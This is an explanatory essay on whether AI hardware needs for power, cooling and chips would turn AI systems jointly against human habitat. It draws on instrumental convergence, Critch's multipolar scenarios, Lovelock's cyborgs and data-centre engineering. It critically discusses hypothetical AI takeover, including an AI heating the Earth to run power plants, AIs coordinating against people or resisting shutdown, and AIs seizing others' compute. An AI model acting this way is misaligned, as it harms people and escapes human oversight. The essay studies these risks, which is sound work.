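# Whether AI systems' non-biological needs set them jointly against human habitat

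## What is being claimed about AI needs and human habitat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on electronic hardware that needs electricity, spare parts and a way to shed heat. This hardware needs no food or oxygen, and much of it would keep working in places where a person would quickly die. Several writers on the dangers of AI have asked what would happen if such machines became numerous and powerful enough to rework the planet to suit their own needs. Some conclude that AIs with different purposes would all gain from the same changes to the Earth, and that these changes would harm people, who would fight them. In the bleakest version of this argument, AIs end up jointly opposed to humanity.

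In this dispute, human habitat means the breathable air, fresh water, farmland and tolerable temperature that people need to live, along with the living systems that maintain them. Non-biological needs are the electricity, heat removal, materials, chip factories and repair that AI hardware needs to be made and to run.

### What an AI system physically is

At the core of a modern AI system is a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. The file does nothing until a computer loads the numbers onto chips and does an enormous amount of arithmetic with them, for example to answer a question or steer a robot. The file can be copied exactly, so a company can run many copies of one model at the same time, on different chips and for different customers. "An AI" can therefore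 mean one running copy or all copies of a model together, and the difference matters when discussing alliances.

The computing power an AI system uses, in chips and running time, is usually called compute. Most of the chips sit in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of computers and their power supplies, network links and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips becomes waste heat, and the building has to remove it or the chips slow down and fail.

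Each data centre depends on a long supply chain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee describe a good part of it in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Their list includes power plants, mines for the quartz that becomes silicon, factories that etch the silicon into chips, and a great deal of repair work. People do much of this work today.

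Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with purely digital aims would still have uses for matter and energy, to make more hardware and to cool the processors it already had. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to the idea that such an AI would have no stake in the physical world.

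### The argument in steps

Assembled from several writers, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems need energy, compute and cooling.
2. They do not need food, air or a stable biosphere.
3. Meeting their needs on a large enough scale damages human habitat.
4. People will resist that damage.
5. All of this holds for AIs whatever their other goals.
6. So AIs have a joint interest against people: each would gain from changes to the Earth that people oppose.

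A stronger version adds a seventh line, that AIs would act together on this interest.

Lines 1 to 3 are claims about physics and engineering. Nobody seriously disputes that computers need power and cooling. The claim that they can do without a biosphere also has wide support, including from writers who see no threat in it. It does not imply that machines would damage the biosphere. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats this independence as the main advantage machines would have over people in settling space. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) lists things an AI can do without (oxygen, organic nutrients, sunlight, biodiversity) and concludes optimistically that an AI could build itself into the rock beneath the surface, where people do not live, and leave the surface to them.

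The claim that AI systems need neither food nor air is true of a chip, but not yet of the industry that makes, powers and repairs chips, because its workers have to eat and breathe.

Whether machine needs damage human habitat depends on scale, and a small version of the effect already exists. The Nation reports that the electricity data centres use is about 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the US average, and that the three gas plants meant to power Meta's data centre in Louisiana have a design life of 30 years. Those plants will serve the needs of machines and add to climate warming. But people ordered them for commercial reasons, and their effect falls far short of making the planet uninhabitable.

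Lines 4 and 5 concern the motives of both humans and AIs. Not everyone might resist the loss of human habitat. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate a world economy that gradually stops serving human beings. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he reports conversations with AI developers who think humanity probably ought to give way to machines. If Critch is right, the conflict would not simply be between AIs and people.

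The AI side of the argument depends mostly on the phrase "whatever their other goals". The usual support for it is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as energy, materials and survival. But the argument needs the stronger claim that AIs with many different goals would want resources on a scale that harms human habitat. An AI that could finish its work with one data centre would have every need in line 1 but no reason to remake the planet.

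Lines 6 and 7 concern the relations among AIs, and the last of them is a claim about coordination. They need the most unpacking.

### Needs, interests and joint action

A car needs fuel in the sense that it stops without it, and a server needs electricity in the same sense. But a car wants nothing and is no worse off with an empty tank, so needing something in this sense is not enough to have an interest in it. Having an interest means standing to gain or lose. An AI's interests would most naturally come from goals that extra electricity or compute would help it reach.

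Another way to draw the line appears in Remmelt Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), an essay on whether anyone could keep self-sustaining AI safe. Ellen quotes Vervaeke, who holds that things matter only to a being that makes and maintains itself. To the degree that machines fail to do so, they "really do not have needs". By that standard, a present-day data centre has only requirements, since people build and repair it. By the standard of goals, an AI agent that works at a task for days might already have a slight interest in compute. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about current systems, and a writer who moves from "AIs need power" to "AIs want power" overlooks the difference.

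Suppose many AIs do have interests. A shared interest is something that would benefit every member of a group, whether or not any of them knows it. For example, all the farmers in a dry valley would benefit from a reservoir upstream. But they may never have thought of building one, or each may wait for the others to pay for it, or they may disagree about who gets the water. They act jointly only if they agree on a plan and carry it out, which often doesn't happen.

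Similarly, AIs could share an interest without forming an alliance. They might all benefit from more power stations without any of them having worked this out, or they might work it out but have no way to trust one another. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still outnumber them and gain the upper hand "if they coordinated against us". Their coordination is a separate premise that facts about chips and cooling do not establish.

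A need that AIs share sets them against people only where meeting it takes away something people will defend, such as a river or a harvest. Wanting cheap electricity, for example, doesn't by itself set AIs against people, who want it too. The argument therefore depends on its claims about damage and resistance.

### A ruined habitat without an alliance

"AIs would ruin our habitat" and "AIs would unite against us" are separate conclusions, and either could be true without the other.

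In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch describes how automated companies could make Earth unlivable for people without joining forces against them. In the story, companies adopt management software because those that refuse it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and similar trades, come to trade mainly with one another and eventually need nothing from outside. The machines do not depend on farmland, drinking water or atmospheric oxygen, which run down until people can no longer survive. No firm sets out to kill anyone.

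Four years later, Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the ways AI might kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intended it. In their unintended scenario, solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than crops, region by region, and pollution that poisons people rises because it doesn't harm machines. The machines kill some people who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which AI systems bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities. These imagined futures show that the outcome is possible in principle without an alliance among AI systems, but they don't establish how likely it is.

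Conversely, AIs that expected people to switch them off might cooperate to prevent it, and they would have this reason to cooperate even if their hardware had no measurable effect on air, water or climate.

The remedy depends on which conclusion a person fears. Stopping AIs from communicating might prevent a conspiracy, but it would do little about a market in which every company needs more power than it did last year. For the market problem, Critch proposes easing the competitive pressure to produce, in addition to giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

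### Three routes to the claim

Writers give different reasons for expecting machine needs to threaten human habitat. The goal-based argument starts from a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the likely result to what people have done to chimpanzees, whose forests are cleared for land and wood, not out of hatred. A reviewer in Lawfare judged the central thesis of their book unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend.

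The selection-based route depends little on AI systems' goals. Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that once machinery maintains and reproduces itself, the parts whose side effects help to produce more such parts will spread, and the environment will drift towards conditions that suit them. Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence and holds that it would end in human extinction. This is a much stronger conclusion than the other two routes require.

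The market-based route operates through ordinary commerce, as in Critch's story of the automated firms. Automated industries come to sustain one another without serving or needing people, a process Critch calls industrial dehumanization. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already noted that people would then lose their leverage as trading partners.

These routes require different evidence. The goal-based route depends on what AIs will want. The selection-based route depends on how quickly and strongly selection would act on machinery, and the market-based route depends on whether laws and customers can keep industry tied to human needs. Only the goal-based route gives AIs motives that could lead them to seek allies.

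### Three replies

One reply is that AIs depend on people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants that supply AI systems with electricity, so an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably doom itself too. This argument has force as long as AIs depend on people. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when there might be self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AIs and machinery that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

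Another reply accepts that AIs would be independent but questions what they would gain by wrecking the Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* by arguing that keeping the planet livable would take a minute share of a powerful AI civilisation's resources, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough for it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that sparing people would take few resources, but answer that it would still take some, and that an AI would need a reason to use them that way.

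The remaining reply is that AIs that need the same chips, power and land compete for them, which counts against an alliance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a future with such rivalry, in which the leading company's two strongest competitors trail it by only a month. But rivalry is much less reassuring about human habitat. Christiano thinks conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because an AI at war with its peers may grab resources it could otherwise have left alone.

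## What do computers need from their surroundings, and how does that differ from what people need?

Most servers run well at the temperatures people choose for their offices. They don't need oxygen, though, and would probably last longer without it. Making their chips requires furnace heat and poisonous gases that no worker could survive up close. Whether these conditions threaten human habitat depends on how fully they can be confined to buildings.

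### Temperature

Data centre operators mostly follow guidelines from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, which published the fifth edition in 2021. According to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*, ASHRAE sorts equipment into classes and gives each class a recommended range, which is best for the equipment, and a wider allowable range, in which it should still work. For ordinary air-cooled servers, ASHRAE recommends that the air entering the machine be 18 to 27 °C. The allowable range is 15 to 32 °C for the strictest of the ordinary classes and 5 to 45 °C for the most tolerant.

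SafetyNow's *Thermal Comfort for Office Work Fact Sheet* gives 20 to 23.5 °C as acceptable for office workers in winter and 23 to 26 °C in summer. Both ranges fall inside the one ASHRAE recommends for servers. ASHRAE puts densely packed machines in a separate class, whose recommended range stops at 22 °C and allowable range at 25 °C, according to Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines*. A room that suits these machines may therefore feel chilly to someone dressed for summer.

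These figures describe the air going into a server. The chips themselves run much hotter, often above 70 °C under load. AI racks now use too much power for air alone to cool them, according to DatacenterDynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines*, but liquid coolant can be warm because the chips are hotter still. FMLink's *ASHRAE’s updated guidance on cooling data centers adds supply water temperature classification* describes an ASHRAE class for cooling water above 45 °C, which could then heat buildings. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said that the company's Vera Rubin systems could be cooled with water at 45 °C, without chillers.

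With the right plumbing, AI hardware can work in surroundings too hot for people. A chip at 80 °C can pass heat to water at 45 °C, but a person immersed in that water would soon die, because the human body has to hold its core near 37 °C and cannot pass heat to water warmer than itself. Every extra degree outside still makes the hardware harder to cool, so a hotter planet would be worse for machines even where they could bear it.

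### Air, water, dust and poisons

The other conditions divide less neatly, and running chips differs from making them.

| Condition | Running servers | Making chips | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | No need for it; it slowly corrodes metal parts | Useful in some steps, harmful in others | Essential; about a fifth of the air at sea level |
| Humidity | Damp air speeds corrosion; very dry air encourages static | Narrow limits | A wide range, but humid heat stops sweat from cooling the body |
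| Fresh water | None in a sealed loop; a great deal where cooling works by evaporation | Large volumes of extremely pure water | A few litres a day to drink, and far more to grow food |
| Dust | Clogs filters and cooling fins | One speck can ruin a chip | Tolerable for a while; fine dust harms the lungs over years |
| Toxic gases | Carbon monoxide does no harm; traces of hydrogen sulphide corrode metal | Some steps use arsine, phosphine and other deadly gases | Deadly or harmful, depending on the dose |

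The clearest difference is that people need oxygen and computers don't. An air-cooled server needs gas flowing over it to carry heat away, but nitrogen does this as well as air. If a data centre lost all its oxygen, the servers would keep running, but any technicians inside would lose consciousness within a minute or so.

Computers are sometimes more sensitive to air pollution than people are. Hydrogen sulphide, the gas that smells of rotten eggs, can corrode copper and silver in electronics at a few parts per billion, thousands of times below the level that injures people. ASHRAE's *Achieving High Reliability Energy Efficiency in Data Center Design Operations* attributes the 2021 edition's revised advice to research on how high humidity and gaseous pollutants together corrode equipment. The advice is for operators to keep the air drier where it is polluted. Machines that spread across the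 Earth would therefore need to avoid some kinds of pollution, though not the kinds that poison only living things.

### Making the chips

Conditions become extreme during production. Refiners turn quartz into silicon in electric furnaces, then melt the purified silicon at just over 1,400 °C and slowly draw it out as a single crystal, which they slice into wafers. Chip factories heat the wafers again, etch them with corrosive chemicals and print patterns on them. The most advanced printing machines work in a near vacuum. Between steps, the factories rinse the wafers in water so pure that it barely conducts electricity. A large factory can use tens of millions of litres of water a day.

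In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen uses the furnace temperature at which silicon melts to show how much the needs of computers differ from those of people. (Ellen gives it as the melting point of silicon dioxide, which is around 1,700 °C.) Flesh burns at such temperatures, and Ellen adds that computation runs best at very low temperatures, which would freeze the water in human cells.

Both statements are broadly right about the material while it is being processed or is computing. But a furnace is a small hot space in a building where people work. The clean room around the wafers is more comfortable for people than most places on Earth, at about 21 °C, with moderate humidity and almost no dust. The air is safe for workers, who wear full suits to protect the chips from skin flakes and breath. Extreme cold reduces electrical resistance, but the refrigeration takes so much energy that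 ordinary data centres don't attempt it.

People have also long used processes hotter than this. Steelmaking heats metal above 1,500 °C without requiring the planet to be that hot.

### A data centre on the seabed

The best-known test of computers in surroundings without people is Microsoft's Project Natick. In June 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder, about the size of a shipping container, 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It held 864 of Microsoft's standard servers in dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. The servers drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid and passed their heat to the sea, and nobody touched them for two years. Microsoft's page *Project Natick* reports that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

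The eightfold difference is a rough estimate because it is based on only 14 failures. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that 6 of 855 servers failed under the sea and 8 of 135 on land. (It did not account for the other nine servers in Microsoft's total.) A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 24, so the servers in the sealed vessel very probably failed less often.

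The reason it did better is less clear. The team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into parts. Microsoft's account of the retrieval also lists humidity and temperature changes among the hazards that servers face on land, and the seabed vessel largely avoided both. Natick changed all these conditions at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of removing oxygen from the effects of the other changes. The researchers took air samples when they recovered the vessel, partly to learn whether gases from cables and other equipment had altered the nitrogen inside.

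Natick also provides little evidence about the AI hardware that draws the most power. Its twelve racks drew about 20 kilowatts each, while an Nvidia rack of the generation launched in 2024 draws around 120, so two of those would have used the vessel's whole power supply.

The vessel also depended on people. Microsoft planned to bring each one up after five years, fill it with new computers and sink it again. Lowering or raising it took a full day, calm seas, and a crew with winches and a barge. Servers that failed early stayed off. The experiment is good evidence that computers can run for years without air or human maintenance, but it did not address where the next set of computers would come from.

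In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centre operations, told DatacenterDynamics that the Natick experiment had worked but that the company was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Chinese companies have gone further, with commercial modules off Hainan and a centre off Shanghai that takes most of its power from offshore wind. Most operators still find it easier to build on land.

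### Do the two sets of needs hardly overlap?

Ellen describes the relation between artificial and organic needs as "mostly non-overlap", and argues from this that selection would push the environment towards what machines require. The operating ranges support this description for oxygen and food but not for temperature, and only partly for humidity, dust and corrosive gases. Needs for fresh water often overlap enough to be a problem, since computers and people may draw on the same river.

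One problem is that Ellen treats tolerating a condition as much the same as needing it. Ellen writes that standardised hardware would not only withstand but "need" a far wider range of heat and pressure than a human body can bear. But hardware that tolerates a wide range of conditions gives its owner less reason to change them. If a machine works anywhere between 5 and 45 °C, its owner has no need to adjust the thermostat, as they would if it worked only at 60 °C. Of the needs set out above, only the production steps require conditions that would kill a person, and those steps take place inside vessels.

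Ellen anticipates this kind of objection and calls the focus on temperature and pressure misleading, because engineers can measure and control both. In Ellen's view, the danger comes from countless subtler conditions that self-maintaining machinery would come to depend on and that no control system could fully track. This may be true, but it is very hard to check, because the essay does not name these conditions, and its main example, the 1,400 °C furnace, concerns temperature, which engineers can control.

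Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, was that a powerful AI could change what it runs on. If silicon hardware turned out to need a hostile environment, the AI might move to biological computing or something stranger. Ellen answered that anything built like living tissue would no longer be artificial in the relevant sense, and that anything made of standardised parts would still face the original problem. Even so, any list of machine needs, including the table above, assumes that those needs stay fixed. Human needs have barely changed in a hundred thousand years, but within a decade engineers redesigned computers to be cooled with warm water instead of cold air.

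### When the box stops being enough

Natick's cylinder was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, so filling it with nitrogen to prevent corrosion took less than 90 kilograms of the gas. The Earth's atmosphere contains about a million billion tonnes of oxygen. An AI would have to run a very large number of servers before removing that oxygen became easier than sealing the servers in nitrogen.

The box works less well for electricity and replacement parts, which must get in, and for heat, which must get out. Tidal currents of up to 9 miles an hour carried away Natick's 240 kilowatts of heat. A one-gigawatt AI campus, a size that several companies are now building, would need about 4,200 such vessels. Carrying away a gigawatt of heat while warming the water by only 1 °C takes roughly 240 cubic metres of water per second, more than three times the average flow of the Thames into London. A strong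 sea current could supply that much water, but a small river could not, and the heat would affect its fish.

Evaporative cooling needs much less water but uses it up. Microsoft puts the water consumption of data centres on land at up to 4.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with none for Natick. At that upper limit, a gigawatt campus would consume about 115 million litres a day. Most sites use far less, and closed loops can cut consumption to nearly zero, though they usually need more electricity for fans or chillers.

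Housing computers in a building with controlled conditions first stops being enough locally, where facilities of sizes that already exist can run into the limits of a river or power grid. Waste heat becomes a problem for the whole planet only at a vastly larger scale. Between those scales, the problem is equipment that cannot sensibly go indoors, such as solar panels, mines and transmission lines. If such equipment covered whole regions, its owners might gain from clearing the trees that shade it, or even from drier air and fewer clouds. This is the most plausible way for hardware needs to become a reason to change the planet itself. It arises mainly from how much land the equipment covers, and the fact that chips don't need oxygen plays only a small part.

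### Lovelock's case for a shared interest

James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, thought that the physical needs of machines would make them protect living things. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of "cyborgs", his word for self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials and descended from today's AI. He expected them to think about 10,000 times faster than people and to help keep the Earth cool.

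Lovelock's reasoning grew out of the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It holds that living things, together with rocks, oceans and air, form a system that keeps the planet fit for life. He estimated that the Sun has brightened by about a fifth over the past 3.5 billion years, yet the Earth has not overheated. He attributed much of this to plants and plankton, which take carbon dioxide out of the air.

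Critics asked how organisms could regulate a planet without planning to. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. As Appleyard explains in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, and white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. When the planet's star grows hotter, white daisies have the advantage and spread, which lowers the temperature. When the planet gets too cold, black daisies spread and warm it again. This keeps the temperature fairly steady without any planning.

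Daisyworld showed that such regulation is possible, but not that the Earth works that way. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism". Meehan Crist recounts in the London Review of Books that Watson also came to doubt that a living planet must regulate its climate. He suggested instead that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable, so anyone able to ask the question would be living on such a planet. Scientists now widely accept the weaker claim that living things strongly influence the air and climate.

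*James Lovelock at 100* (2019), by the business writer Peter Fisk, republishes an extract from the book that contains the argument about machines. Lovelock grants that electronics could in theory withstand perhaps 200 °C. But he holds that an ocean planet would become destructively corrosive if its surface passed about 50 °C, so the limits for organic and electronic life on Earth nearly coincide. He argues that machines would therefore have to keep the Earth well below 50 °C, that organic life would be their available means of doing so, and that they would want people as collaborators. For this reason, he considers a war between humans and machines highly unlikely.

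The 50 °C figure is an average for the whole planet, now about 15 °C, not the temperature at which a server switches itself off. In another extract from the book, published as *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock puts the limit at 47 °C. At that point, he writes, more water vapour would enter the air and trap more heat, which would evaporate more water, until the Earth came to resemble Venus. He considered it very unlikely that the whole surface would approach 47 °C in the imaginable future. His more immediate worry was that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might disable the planet's cooling, and that a warm Earth would withstand such a shock less well than a cool one.

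The exact limit is open to dispute. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) discusses research that sets the upper limit for land plants at 338 kelvin, or about 65 °C, based on a grass that grows in hot volcanic ground with help from a fungus. That would let some plants last until the runaway heating began, though people would have died long before. Lovelock's central point, that no machine now in prospect would do well on a planet like Venus, doesn't depend on the exact number.

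### Do machines need living things to stay cool?

The argument that the new beings would need a living Earth because they need a cool one is much weaker. Lovelock himself suggested, in the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, that they might cool the planet with reflective mirrors, and he thought geoengineering was well within their abilities. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that they would probably use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving organic life. But Appleyard, who helped Lovelock finish the book, says Lovelock's view was that silicon life alone could not maintain Gaia.

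In Daisyworld, white daisies cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but a white sheet of the same size would cool it just as well. The daisies also adjust automatically, spreading when it gets hot and dying back when it gets cold. Machines able to measure temperature and move mirrors could do the same. Mirrors would not make oxygen or grow food, but Lovelock's cyborgs need neither.

If living things did turn out to be the most efficient way to cool the planet, the ones doing the cooling would mostly be trees and plankton. Crist doubts that people are needed to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep them out of nostalgia. Lovelock's answer in the BBC interview was that humans contribute to the system more through intelligence than through metabolism. It is unclear why the cyborgs would need human intelligence, though, since he expected them to be thousands of times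 more intelligent than people.

The timescale also weakens the argument. The Sun will not make the Earth too hot for people for several hundred million years. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (2019), Lovelock told Corey S. Powell that such a span would seem an eternity to cyborgs and that they might not worry about it. If so, the brightening Sun gives them little reason to protect anything now. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes is a better motive, but mirrors would serve for that too.

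Lovelock thought the partnership would probably end with the death of organic Gaia. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from the book, he writes that "initially at least" the new beings will need the organic world. Later in the argument, he calls oxygen "a nuisance" and says the planet has far too much water for the machines. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, describes a possible successor to organic Gaia, with silicon "plants" that generate electricity, falling oxygen and a brown sky. How long people would have is unclear. Powell reports that Lovelock thought the age of cyborgs could last a billion years or so, while Appleyard reports about a century.

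Lovelock gives a fair reason to think that people and machines would both need the Earth to stay cool, which counts against the view that whatever suits machines is bad for people. But a cool planet with no oxygen would meet his machines' needs and kill everyone. Human habitat would be safe only if machines depended on the living part of the system, and his own account of mirrors and of oxygen as a nuisance gives little reason to expect that they would.

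### Heatwaves and drought today

Computers and people already share a need for cool weather on a small scale. In July 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record, cooling systems failed at London data centres used by Google and Oracle, and both companies shut down some equipment. That September, extreme heat in California knocked out Twitter's entire Sacramento data centre. The cooling systems failed because engineers had designed them for milder weather, although the chips themselves could have tolerated much hotter air than people can.

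Heat also affects data centres through the power supply. In the same summer, the French utility EDF cut output at several nuclear plants because the rivers that cooled them had become too warm to take more heat without harming wildlife.

Operators usually respond to heat by improving the data centre itself, with bigger chillers or hardware that accepts warmer water. This protects the servers but does nothing for people living nearby, and if the extra electricity comes from gas or coal, it also adds to the warming. Heatwaves cause problems for both computers and people, but that is only a weak reason to expect a shared effort against climate change, even now, when people make all the decisions.

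Drought can bring the two sets of needs into direct conflict. In 2021, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had its worst drought in more than half a century. TSMC, the largest chipmaker there, trucked in water. The government shut off irrigation to tens of thousands of acres of farmland to keep homes and factories supplied, and paid the farmers for the crops they could not grow.

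## Would AIs with different goals all want more energy and compute?

An AI that wanted as much as possible of almost anything would have some use for more energy and compute. Critics of the goal-based route rarely dispute this, but they doubt that AIs will have such open-ended goals, or that an AI would accept any sacrifice to get a resource merely because it could use it.

### From a chess robot to a boiling ocean

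The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In the abstract, available as Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicts that goal-seeking systems will try to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. His example in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use extra money to pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess well.

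In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue whatever would help with a wide range of goals. Examples include surviving, acquiring resources, keeping their goals unchanged, and improving their thinking and technology.

Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might care only about calculating the digits of pi, but it could still use more resources to run faster or for longer, back itself up or build defences. Even an AI that cared about only one small region of space could use computers elsewhere to work out the best plan for that region. Bostrom expects such an AI to send out self-copying probes and create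 "a sphere of expanding infrastructure centered on the originating planet". He called this outcome infrastructure profusion in the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom's prediction concerns an AI without serious rivals. For AIs that compete with others of similar power, he writes that expansion may not be worthwhile, and that strategy complicates the prediction in ways nobody fully understands. This is a large exception for an argument about many AIs with different goals.

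In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AIs with strange goals that nobody chose, and expect those AIs to direct resources towards those goals, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that an AI could probably get more of whatever it wanted by collecting more sunlight and running more computers. The book's fictional scenario ends, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, with an AI called Sable building fusion plants until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The oceans boil away as coolant, and Sable eventually turns the whole planet into factories, solar panels and computers.

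The inference behind this ending has several steps:

1. Training gives an AI a goal that leaves out human welfare or gives it very little weight.
2. With more energy and compute, the AI could reach its goal more fully, sooner or more surely.
3. The AI never reaches a point where it has enough.
4. It can build its own power plants and computers, and nobody can stop it.
5. Each new plant is worth more to the AI than it costs, so the AI keeps building.
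6. Fusion fuel is plentiful, so the limit on building becomes the rate at which the planet can lose heat.
7. The AI lets the Earth get as hot as its machines can bear, and people die well before that.

The last two steps rest on ordinary physics. The Earth can lose the machines' waste heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates faster, so an AI that tolerates a hotter surface can run more power plants. Seawater is a good coolant because boiling it away absorbs more than five times as much heat as warming it from freezing to boiling point, but the steam leaves that heat in the atmosphere. All this would take far more power than people now use.

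Sable wants the electricity from the power plants and tolerates a hotter Earth as a side effect. Two AIs in this position might each want more power plants for itself and fewer for the other.

Instrumental convergence supports step 2 and perhaps part of step 5, but the other steps need separate support. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It) that the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources".

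### A theorem prover and a steelmaker

Suppose one AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and another's is to make as much steel as possible. Both can run companies, design machines and hire builders.

At first, an AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make steel would have similar plans. Both would want to keep running, because neither could pursue its goal while switched off. Both would also want chips and electricity. The prover would use chips to search for proofs, and the steelmaker would use them to plan mines and design furnaces. The steelmaker could also use electricity to produce hydrogen, which removes the oxygen from iron ore. Making steel this way takes roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the gigawatt that a large AI campus draws would be enough to make about 2.5 million tonnes a year.

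Later the two AIs' plans would diverge. The steelmaker needs enormous amounts of iron ore, which the prover has little use for. At some point the steelmaker would gain more from another furnace than from another data centre, while the prover would go on buying chips. The prover might also find a method that proves ten times as many theorems on the same hardware. The steelmaker has less room to improve its efficiency, because chemistry sets a minimum on the energy it takes to turn ore into iron. Both AIs would want cheap electricity, but in different amounts, and they would mine different parts of the Earth.

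Suppose the prover's goal is to settle one conjecture and the steelmaker's is to make 1,000 tonnes of steel. A data centre and a small mill might be enough. Bostrom anticipates this objection with the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count forever, provided it had no better use for those resources and lost nothing by acquiring and using them.

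That proviso matters a great deal. If each round of checks cuts the remaining doubt tenfold, nine rounds leave at most one chance in a billion of a mistake. A tenth round is then worth less than a billionth of the goal, so even a very slight dislike of using electricity would stop the AI from running it. The paperclip example shows that an AI with a small goal could still want a lot of energy and compute, but it gives little reason to expect one to use the whole planet to check its paperclips.

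Deadlines also change the result. A short deadline removes the reason to rebuild the Earth but can strengthen the reason to steal existing compute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Similarly, a prover with a Friday deadline has no use for a power station that will take three years to build, but it might have a strong interest in taking over other people's data centres before the deadline.

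A goal can also limit how an AI pursues it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would have a reason to stay small. A less extreme rule might require the steelmaker to leave rivers, farmland and air unchanged. But every steel mill warms the air a little, so an absolute ban on changing them would forbid all steelmaking. A rule that sets a fixed penalty for damage would allow some steel, but enough steel could outweigh any such penalty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the term "rapid swamping" for a similar problem, in which an AI could gain so much of what it values that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

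Most jobs people give AI agents today, such as fixing a program or booking a flight, are small and finite. But a manager who means no harm could also tell an agent to "increase the company's profits", a task with no end point.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents reach many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

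Thorstad uses money to show that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Gallow adds that it matters how much effort it takes to get something. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, who still doesn't plan to spend a lifetime trying to earn it.

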